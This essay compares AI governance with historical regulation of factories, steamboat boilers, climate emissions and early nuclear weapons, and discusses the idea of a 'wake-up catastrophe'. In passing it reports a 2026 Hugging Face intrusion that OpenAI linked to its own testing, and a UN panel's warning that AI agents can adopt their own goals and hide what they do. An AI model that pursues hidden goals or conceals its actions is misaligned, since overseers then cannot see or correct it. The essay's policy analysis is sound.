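Nuclear controls fit AI worst where AI is an ordinary commercial product that people buy, copy and use every day. Steam engines and fossil fuels were commercial products too, and governments have tried to limit the harm from both without closing the industries. These histories support two rival comparisons for AI, one with industrialisation and one with climate policy, and they lead to different advice.

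### Four inspectors for four thousand mills

No government planned the Industrial Revolution. Private firms in Britain adopted new machines because they were profitable, and the benefits and harms spread over generations. One early harm was that young children worked long days in cotton mills. Parliament limited apprentices' hours in 1802 and passed laws for other children in the mills in 1819 and 1825. It left enforcement to local magistrates, so in practice mill owners could decide whether to comply.

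The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, and limited those between nine and 13 to 48 hours a week. According to the UK Parliament, its most important part was a system of inspection. The government appointed four inspectors, who could enter any working mill by day or night and make binding rules, as the extracts from the Act on The Victorian Web show. But there were about 4,000 mills, so an inspector who visited three every day would have needed eleven months to see each of his mills once.

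In January 1839 Leonard Horner, one of the four factory inspectors, told the government that many factory owners and workers were evading the law (The Peel Web, *Inspectors of Factories*). Even so, the number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after 1833 (Ruhr University Bochum, *Factory Acts*). England did not register births until 1837, so inspectors could rarely prove that a child was too young, and the real fall may have been smaller.

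Parliament strengthened the system slowly. In 1844 it gave the inspectors' assistants the right to enter mills. It extended the rules to all industries in 1867, according to the table of laws in The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act*. Britain had passed its first factory law in 1802, so it took 31 years to appoint its first professional inspectors and 65 years to cover industry in general.

### Two laws against exploding boilers

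American steamboats did their harm much more visibly, since a boiler bursting on the Mississippi or its tributaries could kill scores of people at once. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and five other states followed. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, explains that these laws achieved almost nothing because each covered only travel within one state. National AI laws could have the same weakness, since AI models cross borders more easily than steamboats.

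In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July Congress passed the first federal safety regulation, which required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year by someone with no stake in making engines or boilers. But *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the system as rather toothless. The law gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was a $5 fee that the owner paid for each inspection. Congress also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

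The 1852 law was much more specific. It set up a federal inspection service and required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case, because crews had been tampering with the valves to get more steam. Inspectors could also license engineers and pilots.

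Langlois and colleagues estimate the person-miles travelled on the western rivers and the number of deaths from explosions per person-mile. A person-mile is one mile travelled by one passenger or crew member. Multiplying the two estimates gives the total deaths below.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832–38, before the first law | 61 | 723 | 257 |
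| 1839–45, after the first law | 61 | 450 | 77 |
| 1846–52, before the second law | 90 | 1,107 | 101 |
| 1853–59, after the second law | 41 | 467 | 26 |

The death rate fell by 70 per cent after the weak 1838 law and by 74 per cent after the strong one, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 law once they allowed for the long-term trend. Steamboats had been getting safer anyway as builders improved the machinery. For example, the pumps feeding water to the boilers used to run off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. While the boat was at the dock, the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Around 1850 many owners installed a separate pump that worked while the boat stood still.

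The 1852 law made a difference beyond this trend. The economists' estimates imply that about 120 explosions would have happened in 1853–59 if the earlier trend had continued, compared with the 41 that did. The expected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. Langlois and colleagues can't rule out other causes, and suspect that federal research on boilers may have saved more lives than the rules.

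Death counts also vary with what they include. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law. The estimates for the western rivers give 238 deaths for all of 1852, so the higher figure must include other waters or be too high.

### Regulate the use or the machine?

People who compare AI to industrialisation usually conclude that governments should regulate harmful uses and leave the technology alone. The Spectator Australia makes this case with electricity, which governments regulated industry by industry rather than through a single department. By contrast, the United States put all military and civilian uses of atomic energy under one commission in 1946. That commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974.

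Dwarkesh Patel, who wants to ban specific destructive uses of AI, has another reason for keeping the rules narrow. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* he warns that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" can mean whatever a government wants. Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticises their tariffs, or dangerous because it refuses to help with surveillance. This is a serious worry. One possible answer is to set measurable limits, as the steamboat law did. An official trying to punish a political opponent could do little with a limit of 110 pounds per square inch. But AI regulators have few such numbers, and those they have, such as limits on compute, are poor measures of danger.

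But the history of steam doesn't support the slogan as it stands. Congress came closest to punishing only the harm in its 1838 law, which relied heavily on lawsuits and criminal charges and had no measurable effect. The law that worked prescribed how to build, test and run steam engines on passenger boats, but didn't cover those in factories. A fairer lesson is that governments can regulate a technology closely where it is most dangerous.

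That is harder with AI. A boiler belongs to one boat, but a hospital and an army can use the same AI model. Rules for hospitals and armies would still cover many harms, but not a dangerous ability that a model acquires in training, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Patel also concedes that AI companies face a collective action problem, because a company that spends more on safety falls behind its rivals. Steamboat owners may have been in a similar position, since each could save money by hiring an unqualified engineer. Owners lobbied the government to license engineers, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that they may have done so partly to solve this problem.

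The main objection to the industrial comparison is that industrial societies had generations to adapt. Congress passed its second steamboat law 41 years after steamboats first appeared on the western rivers, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT only four years ago. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sees Britain's Industrial Revolution as a model of success, expects that people will have to rebuild all human institutions for AI at an accelerated pace. He calls this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken.

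Much of the old delay was arguably unnecessary. Explosions on the western rivers fell from 16 in 1852 to five in 1853, so a good law worked almost at once, and Congress could have passed it earlier. But the inspectors of 1853 had an easy, safe test for weak boilers. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler filled with cold water under pressure cracks without exploding. AI developers have no equally safe way to push a model until it fails. Americans could also learn from their mistakes, because the explosions, though terrible, left Congress able to try again. One historian estimates that they killed 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848.

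### An early warning and rising emissions

Scientists foresaw the danger of climate change. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the earth. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the evidence. In 1992 they agreed on a convention that aims to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, and almost every state joined it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it.

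In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left the agreement in January 2026, for the second time.

Meanwhile, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. The agreements did some good. Emissions in the European Union have fallen by more than a third since 1990, and scientists now expect less warming this century than they did before the Paris Agreement. But global emissions are still near their highest level ever, 37 years after governments founded a panel to warn them, so the agreements can't be called a success.

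This history resembles AI in ways that nuclear history doesn't. A profitable industry produces the danger as a by-product of something people want. Most of the damage falls on others, and it builds up gradually, with no single day when everyone can see that disaster has arrived. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren extends the comparison to the fear of a point of no return, such as a tipping point in the climate or runaway self-improvement in AI. Dahlgren also suspects that both are mainly problems of political will, and quotes Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who thinks about 40 known measures would probably remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. The claim about political will is easier to accept for climate change, because engineers can measure how much carbon dioxide a wind farm saves, but nobody can yet check whether those 40 measures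 would be enough for a superintelligence.

### Why each country waits for the others

Economists explain slow progress on emissions through the free-rider problem, in which everyone gains from an effort whether or not they contribute to it. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each can cut its emissions at a cost of $4 billion. Each cut prevents $10 billion of damage, spread evenly, so every country gains $1 billion from each cut, including its own. A country can then expect these results, in billions of dollars:

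| | It cuts | It doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine cut | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 |
| None of the others cut | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |

Each country is $3 billion better off if it doesn't cut emissions, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, they all get nothing, although each would have gained $6 billion if they had all cut. Knowing more about the climate would not help them, because they already know exactly how much damage they face.

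Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of $4 billion, and each cut brings $10 billion in benefits, shared equally among them. A country gets only $1 billion back from its own cut, so it loses money by acting alone. Two changes would make cutting worthwhile without an agreement. If there were only two countries, each would get $5 billion from its own cut, which is more than the cost, so each would cut even if the other did not. Or if the cost fell below $1 billion, all ten countries would cut. Cheap solar panels have begun to lower the cost of cutting emissions from electricity, much as substitute chemicals helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer. For AI, this is a good argument for research that makes safety cheaper, because a company doesn't need to trust its rivals before adopting a safeguard that costs it almost nothing.

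### Fewer actors and a bigger prize

Far fewer decision-makers control AI development than control greenhouse gas emissions. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the historian Niall Ferguson sees two arms races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. He thinks the rivalry with China largely explains why Washington doesn't restrain the companies, so an agreement between the two countries would have to come first.

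The two-country example seems to favour such an agreement because it leaves out what a country could gain by continuing alone. A country that keeps burning coal while others stop gains some trade, but one that keeps building AI while its rival stops may gain a lasting military advantage. Suppose a country that continues alone takes a further $3 billion from the other. The country that holds back then loses $2 billion, and the one that races gains $8 billion, more than the $6 billion it would get if both held back. Each country is again better off racing, whatever the other does. An agreement is easier to negotiate and check among a few countries, but they would still need one.

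The number of developers stays small only at the frontier. Others catch up within months, so a treaty between two governments might slow the next generation of models while current models continue to spread.

Unlike most polluters, AI developers may bear the risk they create. Oil executives could expect other people to suffer most from a warmer climate, and Exxon publicly cast doubt on climate science for years after its own scientists had predicted the warming. If a superintelligence killed everyone, it would kill its developers too. This may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about their own products, but it doesn't mean they will stop building them. A company that stops alone reduces the danger only slightly if its rivals continue, and its leaders may believe that the world is safer with them in front. Other harms from AI, such as fraud and lost jobs, can fall mostly on people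 outside the companies, as the harm from pollution does.

The science of AI risk is also less settled than climate science. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, and they can measure the gases responsible. AI experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible, and AI risk has no unit, like a tonne of carbon dioxide, that a treaty could require countries to cut. Governments that dispute the size of the danger may see a proposed treaty as a rival asking them to give up something valuable, rather than as a way to solve a free-rider problem.

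### A scientific panel for AI

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt called in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. Two bodies now do part of the work they proposed.

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the writers had the final say over its content. The United States declined to back this edition, although it had supported the previous one. The writers assess evidence but make no policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.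 Between editions they publish shorter updates, such as the *Second Key Update* (2025) on technical safeguards and risk management.

The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts come from all regions, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, co-chairs it. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 for a meeting of governments in Geneva, and its next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel covers safety as well as AI's effects on areas such as the economy, education and human rights.

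In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations), Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the panel with the IPCC. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries line by line. Each cycle of reports takes six or seven years, and an AI report on that schedule would be out of date by the time it was published. The UN panel reports every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, though these get less scientific scrutiny. Its founders also kept governments out of the writing, which protects the experts from political pressure but makes it easier for governments to dismiss findings they never approved. Independence from companies may be harder to secure, since four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

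The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief in September 2026, on the intrusion at Hugging Face that OpenAI had linked to its own testing. In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

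Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that describing a company's misconduct as misalignment turns it into a technical mystery. They would rather rely on the company's legal liability, which requires no agreement about catastrophic risk. Americans had a similar dispute about steamboat explosions, which many people blamed on drunken or ignorant engineers and others blamed on the boilers. An 1852 law required engineers to be licensed and boilers to be tested. Liability should work better against AI companies than it did against steamboat owners, because the companies have far more money, though no company could pay for the worst disasters that people fear.

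A panel can help even when governments disagree about policy. In 1830, after a boiler explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis, the House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Confusion about the causes continued until 1849, when a government report quoted the findings at length and the government printed 10,000 copies.

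Scientists studying AI may not have as long to spread their results as climate scientists did. On the page presenting its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. Faster reports would reduce the delay, but the IPCC's history suggests that governments can have good evidence for decades and still wait for one another to act.

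The three comparisons lead to different expectations about who will deal with the dangers of AI, when, and at what level.

| Comparison | Who acts | When | At what level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leading states, which then try to stop others from catching up | Once leaders see a rival's project as a threat to their security | Agreements between states, backed by control of scarce materials |
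| Industrialisation | Lawmakers and inspectors, with support from some firms | After visible harm, and often decades after the first weak law | National, one industry or use at a time |
| Climate change | Almost all governments, with advice from a scientific panel | Promises soon after the warning, but large cuts only when they become cheap or popular | Global goals, with each country choosing its own measures |

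## What is a wake-up catastrophe, and where does the idea come from?

A wake-up catastrophe is a disaster that prompts a society to deal with a danger. Some people think societies act on every great danger only after such a disaster. For example, steamboat explosions killed more than two thousand people on the western rivers of the United States before Congress passed a law that worked. The idea is sometimes named after Weizsäcker, which could mean either of two well-known Germans.

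### Which Weizsäcker?

Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker (1912–2007) was a physicist who worked on Germany's wartime nuclear research and later turned to philosophy and peace research. His son Ernst Ulrich is an environmental scientist. According to the International Resource Panel's *Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker*, he became co-president in 2012 of the Club of Rome, which is known for warning about the limits of economic growth. Searches in German and English found no text in which either man says that societies respond only after disasters.

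Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker came close to this idea in a 1996 interview, published as *Gespräch mit Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker* (Schaaf and Spitzer, 2006). When Spitzer complained that most physicists didn't want to think about the political effects of their work, Weizsäcker replied that this was a very old human problem. He said people fail to take necessary actions seriously, even possible ones, because things are still going fairly well. He had repeatedly found that people were much more alert to such questions in times of great misfortune.

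His main example was the church. Protestant sermons had left him doubtful as a young man. But the Confessing Church, which resisted Nazi control of German Protestantism, suddenly convinced him, because its members were dealing with something their lives depended on. In prosperous West Germany, he thought, Christians went back to behaving like everyone else. He found the Confessing Church's seriousness again in East Germany, which he visited every year from 1957. He concluded that people apparently have to be badly off in some recognisable way before they take these things seriously enough.

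This is much weaker than the idea named after him. He was describing how long hardship makes people serious, not how one disaster makes a government pass a law, and someone can be alert to a danger without doing anything about it. He also didn't recommend waiting. He told a fable about three frogs that fall into a barrel of milk. The optimist paddles happily until the fat clogs its breathing, and the pessimist does nothing and drowns. The realist has no idea how to get out but kicks for two hours, until there is butter under its feet and it can jump. Weizsäcker said he would be glad if the frog kicked just for fun, but that it should kick even if it started only when it saw that it would otherwise die.

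His own life doesn't fit the idea very well either. In early 1939 he learned at Otto Hahn's institute that a chain reaction might be possible, and that evening he visited his friend, the philosopher Georg Picht. They talked for half the night and reached three conclusions, six years before Hiroshima. If atomic bombs were possible, somebody would build them. If somebody built them, somebody would use them in war. Humanity would therefore have to abolish war or destroy itself.

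After the war Weizsäcker expected the United States and the Soviet Union to go to war within about ten years. In 1952 he spent three weeks in Brazil considering a job there, mainly because he hoped his family might be safer. He gradually came to think the bomb itself had made this war unlikely. Governments had not dared to fight it, though they had not abolished war. If he was right, fear of a future war restrained them, although they had also seen what two bombs did in 1945.

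His other work also aimed to prevent the disaster. *Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker* (Bartosch, 2015) includes part of a study of the effects of a nuclear war, which gives those effects as a reason to prevent one. In a heading in a 1988 text, he called a third world war probable and said it was necessary and possible to eliminate war as an institution.

Ernst Ulrich's remarks fit the idea even less well. In about 2009 he told Strothmann, in *Revolutionäre Veränderungen sind unumgänglich* ("Revolutionary changes are unavoidable"), that stopping climate change would take a revolution. He said it could come in small steps, as the Industrial Revolution did, and need not cause extra social suffering. He wanted governments to raise energy prices each year by the percentage that energy efficiency had improved, so that saving energy would always pay.

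He was also unsure how much people learn from a disaster. When Call Magazine asked him whether humanity had learned anything from the coronavirus pandemic, he said the lessons were both good and bad. People had noticed they could live without constantly flying to Tenerife, but had also become much more self-centred. In the magazine's *Ihre Meinung zur neuen Atomkraft?* he predicted that endless consumption would return as soon as the virus was gone. He therefore wanted to put a price on the use of nature, which would still influence people after they had forgotten the pandemic.

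### How much harm does it take?

A wake-up catastrophe is a disaster grave enough to make a society act on a danger, yet small enough to leave it able to act. Let A be the smallest harm that would make a particular society act, and S the smallest harm that would leave it unable to act. A wake-up catastrophe does at least as much harm as A but less than S. If A is at least as large as S, no wake-up catastrophe is possible, because any disaster bad enough to make the society act would also leave it unable to.

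In real societies, A depends on who the victims are, whether people agree on the cause, and how used they are to the harm. Hempel and Markwart, who study how people use the word "catastrophe", quote an observation that people go on treating countless small emergencies as exceptions to an imaginary norm, even when they happen often enough to be normal. In this way, a society can get used to an amount of harm that would have shocked it if it had all happened on one day.

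Several other terms overlap with this one.

| Term | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up catastrophe | Great harm that makes a society act on the danger and leaves it able to | The North Sea flood of 1953 killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, and the Dutch then built the Delta Works, a huge system of dams and barriers. |
| Warning shot | An event that reveals a danger before its worst form arrives, with or without great harm | In 2026 Hugging Face contained an intrusion that OpenAI linked to its own testing. |
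| Near miss | An event that could have become a disaster and did not | In 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged a report of incoming American missiles to be false. |
| Focusing event | A sudden, harmful and widely known event that pushes an issue up the public agenda | In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. |
| Terminal catastrophe | A disaster after which no recovery or correction is possible | In 1942 physicists considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. |

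A wake-up catastrophe is usually a focusing event too, but a focusing event may change only what people talk about. Four months after the Sandy Hook shooting, the US Senate rejected wider background checks on gun buyers. People can learn from a near miss only if they hear of it, and the public did not learn about Petrov until the 1990s. "Warning shot" and "near miss" can both describe events that hurt nobody, so someone who predicts an AI warning shot is not necessarily predicting a disaster.

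People can recognise a wake-up catastrophe only afterwards, because the definition depends on how the society responds. The response doesn't have to be the right one, so a flood still counts even if the government reacts by building a dike in the wrong place.

### Three claims that people run together

People who say that societies learn only from disasters may mean one or more of three things. The descriptive claim is that societies act on a great danger only after a disaster. The causal claim is that the disaster produces the right action. The practical claim is that people who worry about a danger must therefore wait for a disaster, or at least prepare for one.

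The descriptive claim is hard to test unless it specifies which disasters count, because history contains so many that one can be found before almost any law. A fair version would count only serious disasters of the kind the law is meant to prevent, in the same society or one it watches closely.

Even if this claim were true without exception, the causal claim would not follow. Everyone who has won a lottery bought a ticket first, but most tickets win nothing. Disasters could likewise come before every good law and still usually lead to bad laws, or none. In *Perspektiven der Katastrophe*, the philosopher Christian Thies takes a middle position based on Hegel. He thinks people can learn from catastrophes, but that progress comes through setbacks and contradictions.

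In his interview, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker describes a case where misfortune led to something much worse than a useless law. He had walked through large parts of Germany in 1932, when unemployment was enormous, and found that people had lost hope. A few months after Hitler took power, their hope had returned. Weizsäcker had despised Hitler until then, but on 1 May 1933 he joined one of the marches because he felt that a man who achieved so much must be capable of something. His father warned him not to be taken in. Misfortune had certainly made Germans ready for a great change, but it did not ensure that they would choose a good one.

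Even if disasters did reliably lead to the right action, people wouldn't have to wait for one. If heart attacks reliably made smokers quit, no doctor would advise a smoker to wait for one. A disaster does harm, other things may also work, and nobody can choose its size. The economist Coyle (2021) recalls the writer Stefan Zweig's observation that things can get slowly worse for a long time without anyone reacting, and that once catastrophe strikes it is too late. In a blog post on AI, Singh expects no "Hiroshima moment" and calls waiting for one an abdication.

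Preparing for a crisis is much easier to defend than waiting for one. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas that are lying around. Anyone who even partly believes this has a reason to draft laws and train inspectors now, because frightened politicians will have little time to think during a crisis. Preparation is also useful if Friedman was wrong, since a government can adopt a well-drafted law without a crisis.

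His word "perceived" also matters, because if people can act on a crisis they merely perceive, the descriptive claim is false as it stands. A good enough picture of a disaster might then lead people to act as a real one would. Several twentieth-century philosophers put a lot of effort into working out whether it could.

### Can people learn without getting hurt?

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the first atomic bomb, didn't expect people to foresee very much. In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", he argued that technology had become too powerful for a small and badly organised planet. In earlier centuries, people could move into new territory when technology caused trouble, but little new territory remained. He thought a ban on dangerous technology would fail because the useful and harmful parts of technology lie too close together. He could recommend only a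 long series of small, correct decisions, made with patience, flexibility and intelligence.

Von Neumann noticed that the desire to abolish war grows greatly after major wars, which is close to what Weizsäcker said forty years later. But he did not trust that desire to last. The revulsion that followed the First World War had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later, and he thought memories of the Second might fade as well. The lessons of a disaster may therefore have to become part of an institution before the people who remember it die. He ended fairly hopefully, writing that humanity had passed similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble". That is encouraging only if the trouble stays below S. Only a species that survived its past tests can look back on them, so humanity's record would look good even if we had been very lucky.

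In the 1980s, the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk asked how large a catastrophe would have to be before everybody saw that they had to change course. Angehrn (1989), in *Krise der Gesellschaft und Krise der Vernunft*, cites his essay "Wieviel Katastrophe braucht der Mensch?" ("How much catastrophe do people need?"). Sloterdijk was suspicious of relying on disasters to teach people. If people accept only a real disaster as proof, each one that fails to convince them seems to call for a bigger one, and the one that finally convinces everyone may leave nobody to apply the lesson. People who warn of a danger can also end up half hoping for a disaster that proves them right. Still, Sloterdijk did not give up the idea entirely, and in 2009 he wrote that the global crisis was the only authority left that could tell people to change their lives.

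Günther Anders, a philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, gave a reason to doubt that bigger disasters teach people more. In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people, but no one can mourn that many or feel guilt in proportion. He thought some events are too large to notice properly, much as some sounds are too faint to hear. A very large disaster might therefore move people less than a small one in which they can picture each victim. Anders wanted people to stretch their imaginations deliberately, through something like moral exercises. The proposal is attractive, but he could not show that enough people, including politicians, would do the exercises.

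Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, tried to make imagining disaster into a method. He began *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The Imperative of Responsibility", 1979) with the thesis that the promise of modern technology had become a threat. In a passage reprinted in the Universität Wien's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, he compares humanity to a Prometheus who has finally broken loose and needs an ethics of voluntary restraint. Loehr (2024), in *Das Wesen das sich selbst vernichten kann*, quotes his basic rule that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth.

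To apply the rule, people have to know what they might lose, and Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear" for finding out. He argued that we recognise what we don't want much more easily than what we do want, so we discover what we value by imagining it under threat. He concluded that people have a duty to imagine the distant effects of their technology and a duty to let those effects frighten them, even though the victims are strangers who may not be born yet. When all of humanity is at stake and nobody can prove what will happen, he wanted people to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

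Unlike the idea of a wake-up catastrophe, Jonas's rule doesn't require anybody to die first, but it works best when only one course of action could end in disaster. If a government fears both a new technology and the diseases or wars that the technology might prevent, the rule doesn't settle which fear should count for more. The rule also raises a political difficulty, because restraint that is supposed to be voluntary still needs someone to enforce it against the unwilling. Loehr notes that, at first sight, socialism seemed to Jonas better suited to the problems of the future because it was closer to renunciation.

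### Treating the disaster as certain

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought fear would not be enough, because people often fail to believe what they know. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Catastrophism", 2002), he cited the philosopher Henri Bergson's memory of the years before 1914, when war with Germany seemed to Bergson both probable and impossible. When the war broke out, it felt natural to him almost immediately.

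Dupuy blamed this partly on the ordinary view of time, in which the past is fixed and the future branches into possibilities. A disaster is then one possibility among many, and people easily assume it won't happen. If they do prevent it, their effort looks wasted because the disaster never happened. Dupuy proposed that people instead think of the future as already fixed and let that future guide what they do now.

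Dupuy took this method from French economic planning. After the Second World War, planners tried to agree with companies and unions on a picture of the future that was attractive enough to want and credible enough to act on. If a steelmaker believed the plan, it built the furnaces the plan assumed, and the forecast came true because people believed it. Dupuy instead wanted a picture of the future so terrible that nobody could accept it, and so credible that people would do what was needed to prevent it.

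The obvious objection is that the planners' forecast makes itself true, whereas Dupuy's makes itself false. People who believe that the disaster is certain will prevent it, and people who believe that it won't happen will relax and let it happen. The Bible has an early version of the problem. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall, the people repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is furious. Anders preferred Noah as a prophet. In his parable from the early 1960s, Noah puts on mourning clothes for people who will die in a flood the next day, and tells them so. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that the prophecy may become false.

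Dupuy replied by adding a small exception. In his view, people should treat the disaster as their fate "barring an accident", and never assume they have removed it for good. He thought nuclear deterrence had worked in roughly this way. Leaders stayed cautious because near misses kept reminding them that war was close. The warning never became simply false, because a war could still have started by accident on any day.

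Suppose that if a forecaster announces no risk, people do nothing and the real risk of disaster is 80 per cent. For every percentage point of risk she announces, they take precautions that lower the real risk by 0.75 points. If she announces that disaster is certain, the real risk falls to 5 per cent, so her forecast is badly wrong. Only one forecast, about 46 per cent, is still correct after people react to it. It solves p = 0.8 − 0.75p, where p is the announced risk. The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that such a forecast exists for elections, provided that voters' reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

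So an honest warning is possible, but in this example it leaves people with a 46 per cent risk, compared with 5 per cent after a false one. A forecaster who mainly wants to save lives has a reason to exaggerate. She can't do so for long, because people who find out will discount whatever she announces next. Certainty can also have the opposite effect to the one Dupuy wanted, as with Weizsäcker's pessimistic frog, which was certain of disaster and did nothing.

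A forecaster whose warning helps prevent a disaster can look wrong even if the warning was right. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent huge sums correcting computer programs that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. Jonas had already answered this kind of criticism in general terms. He wrote that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it would be very unjust to mock them later because things did not turn out so badly. Their embarrassment, he added, may be to their credit.

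Someone who raised a false alarm can give the same answer, so the outcome alone doesn't show who was right. It helps to look at places that took few precautions. Sceptics about the computer problem pointed out that countries that spent much less on repairs also had little trouble, which is reasonable evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary. Nobody could make that comparison for a disaster that would have struck the whole world at once.

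## Did Hiroshima lead to control of the bomb?

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left no doubt about what an atomic bomb does to a city, whereas people can still argue about how bad the computer failures of 2000 would have been. The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. If a disaster can make governments bring a danger under control, these bombings should have made them control the bomb.

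Conditions were also unusually favourable to international control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) look for lessons for AI in the attempts to control the bomb between 1944 and 1951. They note that the bomb appeared at the end of a war that most people saw as a catastrophe, and that the world saw the bomb's victims. A future technology may not do such visible harm before governments have to decide how to govern it.

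### Warnings before Hiroshima

Leo Szilard saw the danger more than ten years before Hiroshima. In 1934 he patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting nucleus split others, and he expected that it could produce explosives. According to AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, he offered the patent to the British military to keep it secret, and they had accepted it by 1936. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, adds that he may instead have wanted to interest the military in the idea. The patent achieved neither aim. Keeping it secret could not stop other physicists from discovering the reaction themselves.

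Szilard had more success in 1939, after the discovery of fission, when he persuaded a number of physicists to hold back sensitive results. The most sensitive was the number of neutrons that each fission releases, because a chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus. Frédéric Joliot-Curie measured this number in Paris and refused to suppress his paper. Its publication led several governments to start nuclear programmes, and the secrecy campaign largely ended. Grace thinks the campaign probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Because the publishing ban was voluntary, a single leading laboratory could end it by refusing to take part.

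The Danish physicist Niels Bohr expected an arms race after the war and wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over its control. He put this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he called for a full exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security", but he didn't explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing weapons. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt disliked disagreeing with people face to face, so Bohr left their meeting believing he had made an impression, but he had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

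A month later Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, gave the secretary of war similar advice. They thought other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start a race with the Soviet Union. Roosevelt's government had good warnings from its own advisers almost a year before Hiroshima, but made no serious plan for control.

### An authority that would own the uranium

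Governments moved much faster once the bomb was public. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to decide what the United States should propose to the commission. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their work appeared in March 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

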